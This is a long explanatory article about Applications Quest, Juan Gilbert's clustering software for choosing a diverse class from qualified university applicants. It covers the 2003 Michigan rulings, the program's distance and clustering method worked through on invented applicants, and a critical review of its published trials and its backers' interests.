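# Applications Quest: Juan Gilbert's software for choosing a diverse class of students, and how it was received

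## The admissions problem the software was meant to solve

Applications Quest is a computer program that helps universities choose a diverse group of students from qualified applicants. The American computer scientist Juan E. Gilbert created it at Auburn University and continued the work at Clemson University and then at the University of Florida. The program measures how much each application differs from every other, sorts similar applications into groups, and recommends the most unusual members of each group for admission. Gilbert wrote it in response to two US Supreme Court rulings on race in university admissions, both issued on the same day in June 2003.

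Race is normally among the things the program compares. Vice titled its 2014 interview with Gilbert *Behind the Color-Blind Diversity Algorithm for College Admissions*, but in it he said that the software "actually uses race, ethnicity, gender" and whatever other attributes a university selects. (An attribute is one item of an application, such as a grade average, an essay or an intended major.) Gilbert claims that the program considers race without giving it preference, meaning that no applicant gets an advantage for belonging to a racial category. This is harder to establish than that a program ignores race altogether.

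### The two Michigan rulings

Both cases came from the University of Michigan. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) concerned the university's main undergraduate college, where counselors scored each applicant out of 150 points, and a score of 100 guaranteed admission. Academic performance could earn up to 110 points, Michigan residents got 10, children of alumni got 4, and an outstanding essay earned at most 3. Every applicant from an underrepresented minority group automatically received 20 points, as did recruited athletes and students from disadvantaged high schools.

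The justices struck down the automatic points for race by six votes to three. They objected that the college awarded the points before considering the applicant as an individual. An applicant with artistic talent rivaling Picasso's could earn at most five points for it, while every minority applicant automatically received 20. The points made race decisive for minimally qualified minority applicants, virtually all of whom were admitted.

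The law school, by contrast, awarded no fixed points. It received more than 3,500 applications a year for about 350 places, and its staff read each whole file, including letters of recommendation, a personal statement and an essay on what the applicant would add to the school. They wanted a "critical mass" of minority students, enough that those students would not feel isolated. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this policy by five votes to four in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion approved of the school's "highly individualized, holistic review", which means judging an applicant on many attributes together, with no single one deciding. Race could count as a "plus" in a particular file and tip the balance for some applicants, and factors could carry different weights. Gilbert designed the software to work under this law, though the Court turned against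 race-conscious admissions in 2023.

So in the summer of 2003, admissions offices had one example of a permitted system and one of a prohibited system, with little guidance on anything in between. The U.S. Supreme Court had allowed race to be decisive for some applicants but not for nearly all of them, and it set no threshold. It also did not say how much individual attention was enough. Michigan's undergraduate counselors had been able to flag unusual files for a closer look, but the Court found this insufficient because flagging was the exception. When the university argued that it received too many applications to review them the way its law school did, the Court answered that "administrative challenges" did not make an otherwise unconstitutional system acceptable.

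More litigation looked likely from the start. Three weeks after the rulings, the Congressional Research Service's *The University of Michigan Affirmative Action Cases* (2003) highlighted the lawsuits that Justice Antonin Scalia had predicted in his dissent. Some plaintiffs would argue that a university had not evaluated applicants enough as individuals, and others that it had pursued its critical mass so eagerly that the goal had become a quota. *Court Case Prompts New Admissions Policies* (Cavanagh, 2003) reported that the Center for Equal Opportunity, an advocacy group opposed to racial preferences, filed a federal complaint against Rice University on August 18, before Rice had settled on a new procedure.

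### What it cost to comply

Michigan dropped its point system and announced a replacement on August 28. The University Record's *New undergraduate admissions policy* described the steps. A trained reader would read each file and recommend a decision. A professional counselor would then read the same file, without seeing the reader's evaluation, and make a second recommendation. A senior manager would review both and decide, and a committee would take the cases where the reader and counselor disagreed. Applicants now had to write one long essay and two short ones instead of a single essay, so there was also more to read. The admissions office began hiring 16 part-time readers and five more full-time counselors.

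The provost, Paul Courant, told Cavanagh that the undergraduate admissions budget would rise from roughly $4.6 million to between $6.1 million and $6.6 million in the first year, then settle at about $5.6 million, roughly $1 million above its original level. A year later, Black Issues In Higher Education's *Programming for Diversity* put Michigan's extra spending at $1.8 million, an increase of 40 percent and within the range Courant had forecast. Michigan typically received about 25,000 freshman applications, so the new process cost about $72 more per application.

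Ohio State University, which had also used points, spent only about an extra $250,000. Part of the difference from Michigan is probably that Ohio State read so few files closely. Its *Admissions process adjusted to ensure diversity* (2003) describes an expected pool of 20,000 applicants, of whom some 11,000 were "presumptive admits" on their academic record and about 2,000 fell short of the academic standard. Those 13,000 got an administrative review, and only the remaining 7,000 got a full reading, at an added cost of roughly $36 each. The cost of holistic review therefore depended a good deal on how many applicants a university thought needed it, and the Michigan figure, which most accounts of Applications Quest cite first, is at the high end.

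Despite the spending, underrepresented minorities made up slightly smaller shares of the fall 2004 freshman classes at both universities. Black enrollment at Ohio State fell steeply. The Associated Press' *OSU Minority enrollment declines* reports 393 Black freshmen, compared with 550 to 575 in previous years. But applications from Black students had fallen by about the same proportion, 28 percent, so the decline seems to have come mostly from who applied and not from how the staff read the files. African American enrollment at Michigan also fell in the first year, but the university's *Financial Report 2005* (2005) projected that the next class would reverse the drop.

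### Gilbert's diagnosis

Gilbert worried early on that universities would look at bills like these and give up. "I got the impression that institutions might say individual review is too hard," he told Black Issues In Higher Education, adding that it could cost them millions a year. In Mason (2004), *Computer program tackles diversity in college admissions*, he credited affirmative action with his own educational opportunities and pointed out that "not everyone has the bank account that the University of Michigan does." The EDU Ledger's 2006 profile, *Getting to Know Dr. Juan A. Gilbert*, reports that he also worried schools would abandon race-conscious admissions simply to avoid lawsuits.

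Some institutions were backing away from racial restrictions. Gilbert and Lewis (2008), in *An Investigation of Computational Holistic Evaluation of Admissions Applications*, give the example of Northeastern University, which opened to white students a scholarship it had created to raise Black enrollment. They also repeat an estimate that more than 100 colleges had voluntarily dropped such restrictions, but it came from an organization opposed to affirmative action, which had an interest in making the retreat look widespread.

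By 2008 Gilbert had added a second complaint about committee reading. He and Chance Lewis, an education researcher at Texas A&M University, argued that holistic review as universities practiced it "is not reproducible." Their example was the University of California at Los Angeles, which had recently begun to have each reader read and score an entire application, sometimes averaging the scores of several readers. Minority enrollment in the freshman class then rose by 2.2 percent. Gilbert and Lewis accepted that the new process appeared to have worked, but they called the result a one-time finding because it depended on the judgment of the particular readers.

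Gilbert and Lewis proposed a test in which two teams of admissions officers, trained in the same holistic process, each fill 20 places from the same 200 applications. The applicants are all academically qualified, but their grades, test scores and achievements vary. If nothing guarantees that both teams will choose the same 20 people, Gilbert and Lewis conclude, the process is subjective and not scientific.

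This is a thought experiment, and they report no trial of it. The test is also very strict. Two teams picking names at random would agree on two of the 20 on average, and teams that agreed on 18 would still fail. A university would want to know where its own staff fall between those figures, but the test as worded shows only whether they pass or fail.

Some independent evidence suggests that an applicant's chances can depend on who reads the file. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?*, a study of 311 admissions officers, found that they defined holistic review in three different ways: reading the whole file, seeing the whole person, or judging achievements against the applicant's whole context. In a simulated admissions exercise, officers who held the "whole context" view were more likely than the others to admit an applicant from a poorer background. However, Gilbert's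 test stipulates two teams with the same training, while the study drew on officers across the field, so officers within one well-run office may disagree less.

A bigger difficulty is that the Court had not asked for reproducibility. It struck down Michigan's old point system and upheld the law school's process, which relied on readers. Yet the point system would have come much closer to passing the two-team test, since two counselors with the same worksheet should arrive at nearly the same totals. A procedure can give the same answer every time and still treat applicants badly, so a list needs more than reproducibility to justify it.

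Gilbert and Lewis also saw a legal risk in decisions that rest on a reader's judgment. No admissions officer, they wrote, can prove that race did not determine such a decision. In *Grutter*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court presumed a university's good faith unless someone showed otherwise. Gilbert also told Vice that the courts allow universities to consider race but forbid them to give it preference, whereas O'Connor's opinion in *Grutter* described the practice it approved as "the use of racial preferences", which the Court expected to become unnecessary within 25 years. Gilbert therefore designed the software to meet a stricter standard than the one in force at the time, which was part of its appeal to universities that feared lawsuits.

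### More qualified applicants than places

Gilbert did not think the lawsuits were really about race. In *A Holistic Quandary*, a 2012 article in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, he called the matter "a capacity issue" because selective universities have more qualified applicants than places and must turn away people who could have done the work. (The magazine disclosed that its parent company owned a stake in Applications Quest.) In the interview with Vice two years later, he said that parents whose child worked hard and was rejected want to know why, and that race is an easy thing to blame. If race were removed from the process, they would blame something else, such as preferences for athletes or the children of alumni. If every qualified applicant got in, he said, there would be no affirmative action to argue over.

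The Michigan plaintiffs fit the description fairly well. The university had rated Jennifer Gratz as well qualified and Patrick Hamacher as within the qualified range. Scarcity explains why rejected applicants are angry, but they win in court on other grounds. In *Gratz*, the U.S. Supreme Court identified the injury as "the denial of equal treatment", not the loss of a place. An applicant who resents the admission of alumni's children has no comparable constitutional claim, so removing race from admissions decisions would remove the strongest legal ground for a suit, even if applicants remained resentful.

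Applications Quest would turn away as many people as a committee does, because software cannot create places, but Gilbert thought it could help a university explain its decisions. He told Mason that if Michigan had been using the program when Gratz sued, the university could have sat her down, shown her the group of similar applications that included hers, and explained why it had accepted others from that group ahead of her.

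### Diversity as difference across the whole application

That explanation relies on an unusual definition of diversity. "It's everything -- it's the whole application," Gilbert told Mason. He considers a class diverse when its members' applications differ across all the attributes a university has chosen to compare. Race is one, along with others such as family income, home region, test scores and grades. Gilbert and Johnson (2013), in *A Study of Admissions Software for Achieving Diversity*, call this "holistic diversity" and describe it as giving equal weight to many factors.

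Gilbert's definition of diversity has support in *Grutter*, where O'Connor praised the law school for seeking a student body "diverse in ways broader than race," but it differs from the school's policy in two ways. The policy made a special commitment to groups with a history of suffering discrimination, and Gilbert's definition does not. A class could become more diverse by his measure while enrolling fewer Black students, if it varied more in other respects. The school also looked for experiences that would enrich a classroom, such as living abroad for years or overcoming a family hardship, while Gilbert's definition counts any difference. Two students with very different grade averages add to the diversity of a class in the same way as two students from different regions, even if no one learns anything from the difference in grades.

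Users of the program can put more weight on some attributes than on others, which Mason noted "leaves the door open for some abuse." Gilbert advised against weighting attributes differently, saying, "If you didn't want it considered, you wouldn't put it on your application."

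## Running the program: from an applicant pool to a recommended list

### Deciding who and what goes in

Applications Quest sorts only students whom admissions officers have already judged qualified, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *A goal of diversity, without litigation* (2008). Gilbert and Lewis suggest defining "qualified" by academic credentials, recommendations or economic status. To reduce the risk of a lawsuit, they advise against using race, gender or national origin at this stage. The program uses those attributes later, when it compares the qualified applicants.

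The cutoff matters because the program does not rank the applicants who pass it. The program recommends unusual applicants, and a grade average far below everyone else's makes an applicant unusual, just as one far above does. If a university sets a low cutoff, some of the recommended applicants may have barely met it.

Staff then choose the attributes. Gilbert told Vice that these can include family ties to alumni, or being the first in a family to attend college, if the university has the information. Grade averages and test scores are numeric attributes. Essays and personal statements are opinion attributes, and a counselor has to read them and rate them from 1 to 10. Race, gender and major are nominal attributes, meaning categories with no natural numeric value.

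Staff still have to read and rate the essays. Gilbert told The Daily Pennsylvanian that decisions made with the program are "reproducible and measurable", but this applies only to the calculation, not to the essay ratings. If two counselors rate an essay differently, the program may produce different lists.

### Turning two applications into one number

The program first puts all numeric and opinion attributes on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare two applications, it takes the gap between them on each of these attributes and squares it. Nominal attributes get no value of their own: the program checks whether the two entries match, and scores 0 if they do and 1 if they do not. Then it adds everything up:

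difference = the sum of the squared gaps on numeric and opinion attributes + the number of nominal attributes that do not match

Statisticians call this the squared Euclidean distance. The ordinary Euclidean distance is its square root, but Gilbert skips that step to save an operation. Skipping it never changes which of two pairs is further apart, but it does affect the averages over many pairs that the program uses later.

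Five invented applicants can show the steps. Their grades and essay ratings are already on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Applicant | Grade | Essay | Race | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | White | Physics |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | White | Physics |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | Black | Physics |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | White | Music |
| E | 0.4 | 0.6 | Latino | Music |

A and B differ only in their grades, by 0.2, so their difference is 0.04. A and E differ on everything. The grade gap of 0.5 contributes 0.25, the essay gap of 0.2 contributes 0.04, and race and major contribute 1 each, for a total of 2.29. The program repeats this for every pair and stores the results in a table that Gilbert calls the similarity matrix, although a larger number in it means two applications are less alike.

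| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| B | | 1.05 | 1.08 | 2.13 |
| C | | | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| D | | | | 1.01 |

The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of applicants. A pool of n applicants has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 applicants make 10 pairs, 1,000 make 499,500, and 20,000 make almost 200 million. No committee could make that many comparisons by hand, and Gilbert wanted a computer to do this part of holistic review.

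### Sorting the pool into clusters

The user now sets the number of clusters and the number of applicants to recommend from each. Multiplying the two gives the length of the recommended list. In one demonstration, Gilbert divided 754 applications into 75 clusters and had the program recommend two from each, for a list of 150. He could also have reached 150 with 50 clusters and three picks from each, or with 150 clusters and one pick from each. He gives no rule for choosing among these combinations, which may recommend different applicants.

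The program can form clusters by splitting or by merging. When it splits, it first finds the two most different applications in the whole pool. Every other application joins whichever of the two it resembles more. The program then splits the largest cluster the same way, and repeats this until it has as many clusters as the user specified.

In the example, A and E are the most different pair. B and C are much closer to A than to E, while D is slightly closer to E (1.01) than to A (1.20). The two clusters are therefore {A, B, C} and {D, E}.

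Merging works in the opposite direction. Each application starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly joins the two clusters with the smallest average difference between their members. Here it would join A with B, then D with E, then C with A and B, ending with the same two clusters. But the two methods can produce different clusters. If the user wanted four clusters from these five people, merging would keep A and B together because they are nearly identical. Splitting would reach {A, B}, {C} and {D, E}, with two clusters tied for largest. Gilbert does not specify which one the program divides next, so it might separate A from B and leave the less similar D and E together.

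Taking the same number from every cluster puts applicants who resemble many others at a disadvantage. In Gilbert's demonstration, the program recommended two of the 18 applications in the largest cluster and two of about 10 in a cluster of average size. Taking equal numbers spreads the recommendations across the pool, but it also makes an applicant's chances depend on how many similar people applied that year.

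### Choosing from each cluster

The Daily Pennsylvanian described the recommended applicant as the cluster member with "the most unique characteristics", and Gilbert and Lewis call this the "most holistically novel" application. The natural way to identify it is by the largest average difference from the others in the cluster. In {A, B, C} that is C, with an average of 1.03, compared with 0.545 for B and 0.525 for A.

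D and E tie, as applicants in a cluster of two always will, because each differs from the other by the same amount. Gilbert does not explain how the program breaks ties, but one reasonable way is to compare each applicant with the whole pool. E differs from the other four applicants by 1.92 on average and D by 1.37, so E gets the place and the recommended list is C and E.

Gilbert measures the result with the Difference Index, the average difference between the applications in a group. It runs from 0% for identical applications to 100% for completely opposite ones. He does not explain how he converts differences into percentages, but each attribute adds at most 1 to a difference, so dividing by the number of attributes gives a scale with those endpoints. The ten differences in the example average 1.424, which, divided by four attributes, gives the pool an index of 35.6%. C and E differ by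 2.26, which gives the recommended list an index of 56.5%.

However, Gilbert also writes that the program selects applications to optimize the Difference Index of the list. Taken literally, this is a different rule. Of the six ways to pick one person from each cluster, the pair A and E has the highest index, at 57.25%, so A would take C's place even though no applicant's details have changed.

If the program splits the pool into two clusters and picks one applicant from each to get the highest index, it will always pick the two applicants it used to make the split. They are the most different pair in the whole pool, and the split puts them in separate clusters. Where the other applicants are placed doesn't affect the list.

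Two programmers could follow Gilbert's description faithfully and write programs that recommend different people. Gilbert's software must contain one rule or the other, so a university that runs it will get a definite list. But anyone who wants to check that list independently, such as a rejected applicant's lawyer, would need the code or a fuller specification.

The number of clusters matters too. With three clusters, C is alone in one, so the program recommends C automatically. The list becomes A, C and E whether the program looks for the most unusual member of each cluster (with the same tiebreaker) or for the highest index. This longer list has an index of 46.3%, lower than that of C and E, mainly because A and C are fairly similar. A shorter list can therefore score higher simply because it is shorter.

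The index also depends on which attributes the university includes. Without major, the same five people would have an index of 27.5% instead of 35.6%. Gilbert and Lewis attribute a large drop in one program's index between two years to a change in attributes. It is hard to judge how diverse a class is from its index alone, and a fair comparison needs two groups of similar size, measured on the same attributes.

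### What the staff can still change

When the program finishes, it emails the admissions counselors, who can open each cluster and look at its members. They can admit people from the recommended list or make their own selections from the clusters. In 2004 Mason said this last choice was entirely up to the university, which could draw names at random or consider factors that are hard to quantify, such as community service. Gilbert thought any of these would be acceptable as long as race did not decide who was selected at that point. But if staff choose within clusters, the university is again relying on their judgment, which was his objection to committee reading.

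Staff can also "adjust the variables and regroup the students", as The EDU Ledger put it. This helps an office that has left out something important, but it also lets an office try different attributes and cluster counts until it likes the names on the list. Every run would be reproducible, so reproducing the final one would not show whether the office had discarded others. A university could rule out this kind of searching by fixing its settings before seeing any results, or by keeping a record of every run.

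### Why categories count for most

Gilbert told Vice that he can prove the attributes "are treated equally." This is true in the sense that each attribute can add at most 1 to the difference between two applicants. But nominal attributes, such as race and major, add the full 1 whenever two applicants' entries differ, while numeric attributes almost never do. A different major adds 1, while a grade gap of half the scale adds 0.25 and a gap of a tenth adds 0.01. In the five-applicant example, race and major account for 13 of the 14.24 points of difference in the matrix, or about 91%. Grades contribute 1.04 and essays 0.20.

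An invented pool could exaggerate this effect, but the effect holds more generally. If grades were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average squared gap between two applicants would be about 0.17. A nominal attribute with two equally common categories differs in about half of all pairs, so it adds 0.5 on average, three times as much. With ten equally common categories, it adds 0.9 on average.

Grades in a pool of qualified applicants are also unlikely to be spread evenly. The summer research program that Gilbert and Lewis studied required a grade average of at least 3.0 out of 4.0. Gilbert specifies only that the software's values end up between 0 and 1. If 0 means an average of 0.0 and 1 means 4.0, the largest possible gap in that pool is 0.25, which adds about 0.06 after squaring. If the software instead sets the lowest average in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1, the gap between a 3.0 and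 a 4.0 adds 1, which is 16 times as much.

This gives some support to an objection from Eric Kaplan, the University of Pennsylvania's interim dean of admissions, who told The Daily Pennsylvanian that selective admissions depends on "very fine distinctions" that software was unlikely to make. The program registers small differences in grades and essays, but squaring makes them even smaller, and a single mismatched category outweighs them. Of the attributes the newspaper gave as examples (hometown, major, grade average, race and family ties to alumni), only grade average is numeric.

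Categories with many possible values cause a different problem. If nearly every applicant comes from a different town, hometown adds 1 to the difference between nearly every pair of applicants. This raises the Difference Index but hardly helps the program identify unusual applicants, because it affects nearly all of them equally. A broader attribute, such as home region, would help more.

User-set weights could correct some of this imbalance. The usual method is to multiply each attribute's score by its weight before adding the scores. A weight of 4 on grades would make the grade gap between A and E count as much as their difference in major. Weights can also make the imbalance worse. If the university doubled the weight on race, D would become closer to A than to E, and the clusters would change to {A, B, C, D} and {E}. E would then be certain of a recommendation as the only applicant in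 its cluster.

A university that follows Gilbert's advice to keep the weights equal can't give race extra weight in this way, but categories keep their built-in advantage. A university can also change the balance without changing the weights. If it enters verbal and quantitative test scores as two attributes instead of one total, test results can contribute up to 2 points instead of 1. Entering several categories that tend to go together, such as family income bracket and being the first in the family to attend college, would likewise count the same underlying difference more than once.

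### The patent on a finer measure

Scoring categories as 0 or 1 gives any two different majors a difference of 1, so physics is as different from economics as it is from music. Gilbert seems to have wanted a finer measure. In the Vice interview he asked, "What's the difference between a physics major and an economics major," and then claimed that his tool could accurately measure the difference between any two applications.

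Gilbert had already patented another approach in *Nominal population metric* (2013), which gives categories a number based on how they occur across a whole population, instead of only checking whether two entries match. He filed the application on January 23, 2008, and the patent office granted it as US patent 8,612,176 on December 17, 2013. Auburn University owns the patent.

The first of the 19 claims in *Nominal population metric* describes how a computer calculates the metric. The computer compares entities that share a non-numerical attribute, such as applicants who each have a major, and forms a pair of values from each comparison. It determines and stores a "coverage percentage" for one or more of these pairs, then uses it to calculate the population metric. The claim gives no formula for either number, but the coverage percentage seems to be the share of all comparisons that produce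 a particular pair. For example, three physics applicants and two music applicants make ten comparisons, of which six are between physics and music, three are between two physics applicants and one is between the two music applicants. The coverage percentages would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

The patent's abstract also mentions a second method, which uses distributions instead of comparisons. Presumably the computer would start with the percentages of applicants who chose physics (60%) and music (40%), so it would not have to go through every pair. Neither the abstract nor the claim specifies how the metric would replace the 0 or 1 in the sum of differences, or whether a rare pairing would count for more than a common one.

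The change could affect how much applicants of different races differ in the program's scoring. Under the 0-or-1 score, a Black applicant and a White applicant differ by 1 on race no matter who else applies. If the program used a score based on coverage percentages, their difference could depend on how many applicants there were of each race. A university that wanted to defend its use of the program would have to know which score its version used.

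The claims are broad. Two of them, covering a computing device and a system, require only the comparisons and the coverage percentage, not the final metric. All three main claims refer to "entities" rather than applicants, so they could apply well beyond universities. Businesses were interested early on. Mason reported that an employer could add a fake application from an ideal candidate to the pool and interview the real people who landed in the same cluster. The employer would then be using the software to find people who are alike, the reverse of its purpose in admissions.

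Mason also reported in June 2004 that Auburn had applied for a patent on Applications Quest. More than three years later, Gilbert filed the application that led to the 2013 patent. It is unclear what became of the earlier application. The 2013 patent covers a way of measuring categories, not the whole sequence from applicant pool to recommended list.

It is also unclear whether that patent is still in force. US patents normally last 20 years from filing, which would take this one to at least January 2028. But according to the USPTO's *Official Gazette of the United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2022), a patent expires on the fourth, eighth or twelfth anniversary of its grant if the owner has not paid the maintenance fee due by then. Those anniversaries fell in December of 2017, 2021 and 2025, so this patent is still in force only if Auburn paid all three fees.

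## Checking the results: who used it and what the trials measured

### Who used the program

Auburn was the first university to say publicly that it would use Applications Quest. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported in April 2008 that Auburn planned to use the program to admit the undergraduate class of 2013, which would start in fall 2009.

It is unclear how far Auburn carried out the plan. When those students arrived, their average score on the ACT, a college entrance test, was 26.2, up from 25.9 the year before, according to The Auburn Plainsman's *More Freshmen With Higher ACTs* (2009). Cindy Singley, the university's recruitment director, told the paper, "We were looking for a well-rounded class." Neither detail is much evidence of what the software did, because the program does not try to raise test scores and many admissions offices want well-rounded classes. The number of admitted students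 who had been on the recommended list would be more useful, but the university does not appear to have published it.

Auburn seems to have kept some connection with the program. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Creating Software to Enhance Admissions Diversity* (2013) mentioned Auburn's enrollment director, Susan Allen. A year later, Vice reported that Clemson and Auburn "already use it in their admissions." Vice did not specify how often staff followed the recommendations or which applicants this covered, so the universities could have run the program on every freshman application or only for a single scholarship.

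The latest use found in public reports was a pilot at the University of Florida, Gilbert's next employer, where the admissions office tried the program on scholarship applications. Gilbert, Roth and colleagues (2018) described the pilot in *Applications Quest*, a presentation to admissions officers at a conference in New Orleans. They reported that the program produced diverse recommendations at the same academic level, in "a fraction of the time" a committee would take. In their summary, they did not give the number of applicants or scholarships, or say whether race was one of the attributes.

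Gilbert worked at all three of these universities, and it makes sense for an inventor to try a tool first where he works. No university without that connection seems to have said publicly that it used the program.

Other schools may have used the software too. The EDU Ledger reported in 2006 that half a dozen universities were "quietly testing" it. Two years later Gilbert told The Daily Pennsylvanian that more than half a dozen schools besides Auburn had used it, but he would not name them, citing a confidentiality agreement. These could be largely the same schools, and they may not have used it to decide whom to admit. In 2006 Gilbert was running a pilot study that compared the diversity of the students various universities had admitted under their existing policies with the diversity of the program's picks. A university could take part in that study without letting the program influence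 its admissions.

Gilbert also gave talks about the program. Virginia Tech's *Speaker asks whether institutions can achieve diversity without giving preference to race* (2008) announced a demonstration and discussion on campus that April, and Princeton's center for technology policy (CITP) advertised a talk around the same time. Neither announcement mentions any plan to adopt the software.

### The published figures

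Gilbert published three comparisons between the Difference Index of a whole pool and that of the program's recommended list. (The index is the average difference between applications, as a percentage.)

| Comparison | Applicants | Recommended | Index of pool | Index of list | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 demonstration | 754 | 150 | 49.90% | 52.96% | 3.06 |
| Summer program, first year | 127 | 50 | 57.0% | 62.3% | 5.3 |
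| Summer program, second year | 176 | 50 | 29.1% | 39.23% | 10.13 |

The 2006 demonstration used applications to graduate school. The largest groups of applicants were from India (257), the United States (201) and China (164). The largest of the 75 clusters had an index of 23.61%, less than half that of the whole pool, so the program did group similar applications together. But the gain from pool to list was small. It was about a fifth of the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the pool's index, which was 14 points.

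The demonstration gives the applicants' average grade at their first institution as about 1.08, which looks wrong because it is roughly a D on the usual American scale of 0 to 4. Perhaps many applicants had no grade on file and the database stored the blanks as zeros. If the program treated those zeros as real grades, it would have counted a missing grade as a large difference between two applicants. Gilbert does not comment on the figure. A university running the program would want to check for this before trusting a list, because missing data can make an ordinary applicant look unusual.

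The summer program is the best-documented case of the software helping to choose real people. A research university in the Southeast, which Gilbert and Lewis do not name, had run a summer research program in science and engineering for minority students since the late 1990s. After legal attacks on such programs, the university opened its program to applicants of every race and adopted Applications Quest to help fill the 50 places.

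There were 127 qualified applicants in the first year. Black students (African or African American) made up 85% of them, White students 6.3% and Latino students 3.15%. Women made up 81.1%, and the average grade was 3.43 out of 4.0. The program also compared other attributes, including the applicants' current institution, their major and whether they were the first in their family to attend college.

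By these percentages, about 108 of the applicants were Black and 19 were not, so even if the software had recommended all 19, at least 31 of its 50 choices would have been Black. Two people drawn at random from that list would differ in race almost 60% of the time, compared with about 27% for the whole pool. The software weighs other attributes too, so it may not have recommended all 19. But in a pool that is mostly Black women, it can raise the index by recommending more men and more applicants who are not Black. A program founded to bring minority students into research might not consider that an improvement.

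In the second year there were 176 qualified applicants. Gilbert and Lewis call this a 35.6% increase, but it is 38.6%. They attribute the increase to a large rise in White applicants. They also report that the index rose by 10.17 points, but the rise calculated from their printed figures is 10.13. Rounding could explain the difference, since a pool index of 29.06% would be printed as 29.1% and would give a rise of 10.17.

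The second year's gain was nearly twice the first year's, but this doesn't show that the program had improved. The university had changed the attributes, and the program had more people to choose from, with 3.5 applicants for each place instead of 2.5.

Gilbert and Lewis report that the administrators were "very pleased" with the first year's results and agreed to use the software again. But they compare the recommended list only with the pool. A list drawn by lottery would on average have the same index as the pool, so the trial shows that the software can beat a lottery on this measure, but not that it beat the staff. The summer program had been running for years, so the applications and selections from earlier summers would have allowed that comparison if the university had kept them.

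### Comparisons with committees

Gilbert and Johnson worked with a major research university in the South, which they call "Experiment University", to compare the program with the university's admissions committee. The program chose applicants under the requirements the committee had set. They concluded that the program recommended a more diverse group than the committee had, at the same academic level and in much less time. Their abstract gives no figures for these results.

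Gilbert made a broader claim to Vice the following year. He said that universities had given him their previous year's applications, and that he had compared the students their committees admitted with the ones the program would have chosen. In more than 30 such comparisons, he said, the program's group was more diverse "in every single case." He did not name the universities or say how much more diverse the program's groups were.

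In all thirty comparisons, the program's class had a higher index than the committee's. But the program chooses applicants because they differ from one another, and Gilbert then measures how much the chosen applicants differ. The committees were not trying to maximize this number and had probably never heard of it. A state university that favors local residents, or one that needs to fill its engineering school, will deliberately admit a group with more in common, and so with a lower index. The comparisons show that the optimization works, but they can't show that the program's class would have been better, or even more diverse in a way the university cared about.

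The size of the gains is also hard to interpret. Suppose the summer program compared ten attributes in its first year, and the index is the total difference divided by the number of attributes. A gain of 5.3 points would then mean that two people on the recommended list differed, on average, by about half an attribute more than two people from the pool. The difference could be in race, major, or college attended.

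Other tests would avoid this problem. Gilbert could have left an attribute, such as family income, out of the calculation and then checked whether the program's list was more varied in that respect than the committee's. He could also have given counts for both lists, such as how many students came from poor families or from each part of the state, so that a university could judge the result by its own idea of diversity.

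### Equal academic level

Universities probably care most about the claim that selecting for diversity does not lower academic achievement. Gilbert told Vice that the group the program selects always has "the same academic achievement level as the group the committee chose", and called it a myth that a university must sacrifice quality for diversity.

It is not obvious why the program's group matched the committee's academically, because the program does not look for high grades. If a pool of qualified applicants has an average grade of 3.5 and the committee picks a group that averages 3.7, a list chosen for variety would probably average near 3.5. For the two groups to match, either the committee must have paid little attention to grades among the qualified applicants, or the university must have set the cutoff so high that everyone left in the pool was about as strong as the students it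 admitted. In the second case, the cutoff would explain the match, and any reasonable way of choosing from the pool would have done about as well.

Gilbert and Johnson write that the program met the same academic levels "using the same academic criteria". They may mean only that everyone on both lists satisfied the university's requirements. That would be true whatever the program chose, since staff remove unqualified applicants before it runs.

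Even if two lists had equal average grades, their lowest grades could differ. A group in which everyone has a 3.5 has the same average as one split evenly between 3.0 and 4.0, but the second group has a higher Difference Index, so the program would tend to favor it. A university worried about students failing would want to see the lowest grades on each list as well as the average.

A computer can compare applications faster than people can, but staff still have to rate any essays. In a rerun of last year's applications, they may already have done that work. A fair test of the claim about speed would count those hours both with and without the software.

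None of these results cover what happened to students after selection. Most of the comparisons with committees could not have measured this, because they used the previous year's applications. Applicants whom the program recommended but the committee had turned down never enrolled, so they have no grades or graduation records to examine. It is also unknown how many of the program's choices would have accepted an offer, and a university's actual class depends on who accepts.

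The summer program was a better opportunity to check the results, since supervisors could have assessed the students' research. Gilbert and Lewis don't report how the students did or whether they went on to graduate school. If Auburn did use the software for the students who entered in 2009, it could have followed them to graduation, but it seems no one has published such a study.

### Who did the evaluating, and who stood to gain

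Gilbert wrote or co-wrote every published result. Lewis worked at another university, while Johnson was in the same computing division at Clemson as Gilbert. The Florida pilot is a partial exception because the admissions office ran it, but Gilbert was the lead presenter. There appears to be no evaluation by people unconnected to him.

He also stood to make money from the program. In 2004, Black Issues In Higher Education reported that Auburn was negotiating to license it to Education Systems, Inc., a California company that sold admissions software called EMAS Pro. Gilbert and the university would share the royalties, and Auburn officials hoped to have the program on the market in time to select students for fall 2005. The company's president, Andrew Nassir, who had a commercial interest in the program, called the concept "very powerful". It is unclear whether they reached a deal. By 2006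 Auburn and Gilbert were offering the software for free.

Auburn was the first university to announce that it would use Applications Quest, but it had also helped to create the program, employed the inventor, hoped to collect royalties and was already a customer of the company it was negotiating with. Its announcement is therefore weaker evidence of the program's merits than one from a university with nothing to gain would have been.

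Some of the press coverage had a similar problem. *Black Issues In Higher Education*, *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education* and *The EDU Ledger* are successive names for the same publication, so their articles are not independent of each other. In 2008 its publisher, Cox, Matthews and Associates, hosted a seminar in Washington called "Diversity Without Preferences: Is it Possible?", where Gilbert presented the program as a technological answer to the affirmative action debate. The EDU Ledger's report on the seminar, *Opponents and Supporters of Affirmative Action Debate Use of Race*, disclosed that the publisher's owners had a stake in Applications Quest. The magazine's 2006 profile of Gilbert has no such note, but the owners may have acquired their stake later.

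## Deciding whether its use is fair and lawful

### Whether considering race means preferring it

The most serious objection came from Roger Clegg, president of the Center for Equal Opportunity, which had filed the complaint against Rice. He told The Daily Pennsylvanian in 2008 that the software still had legal problems because it explicitly used race as a factor.

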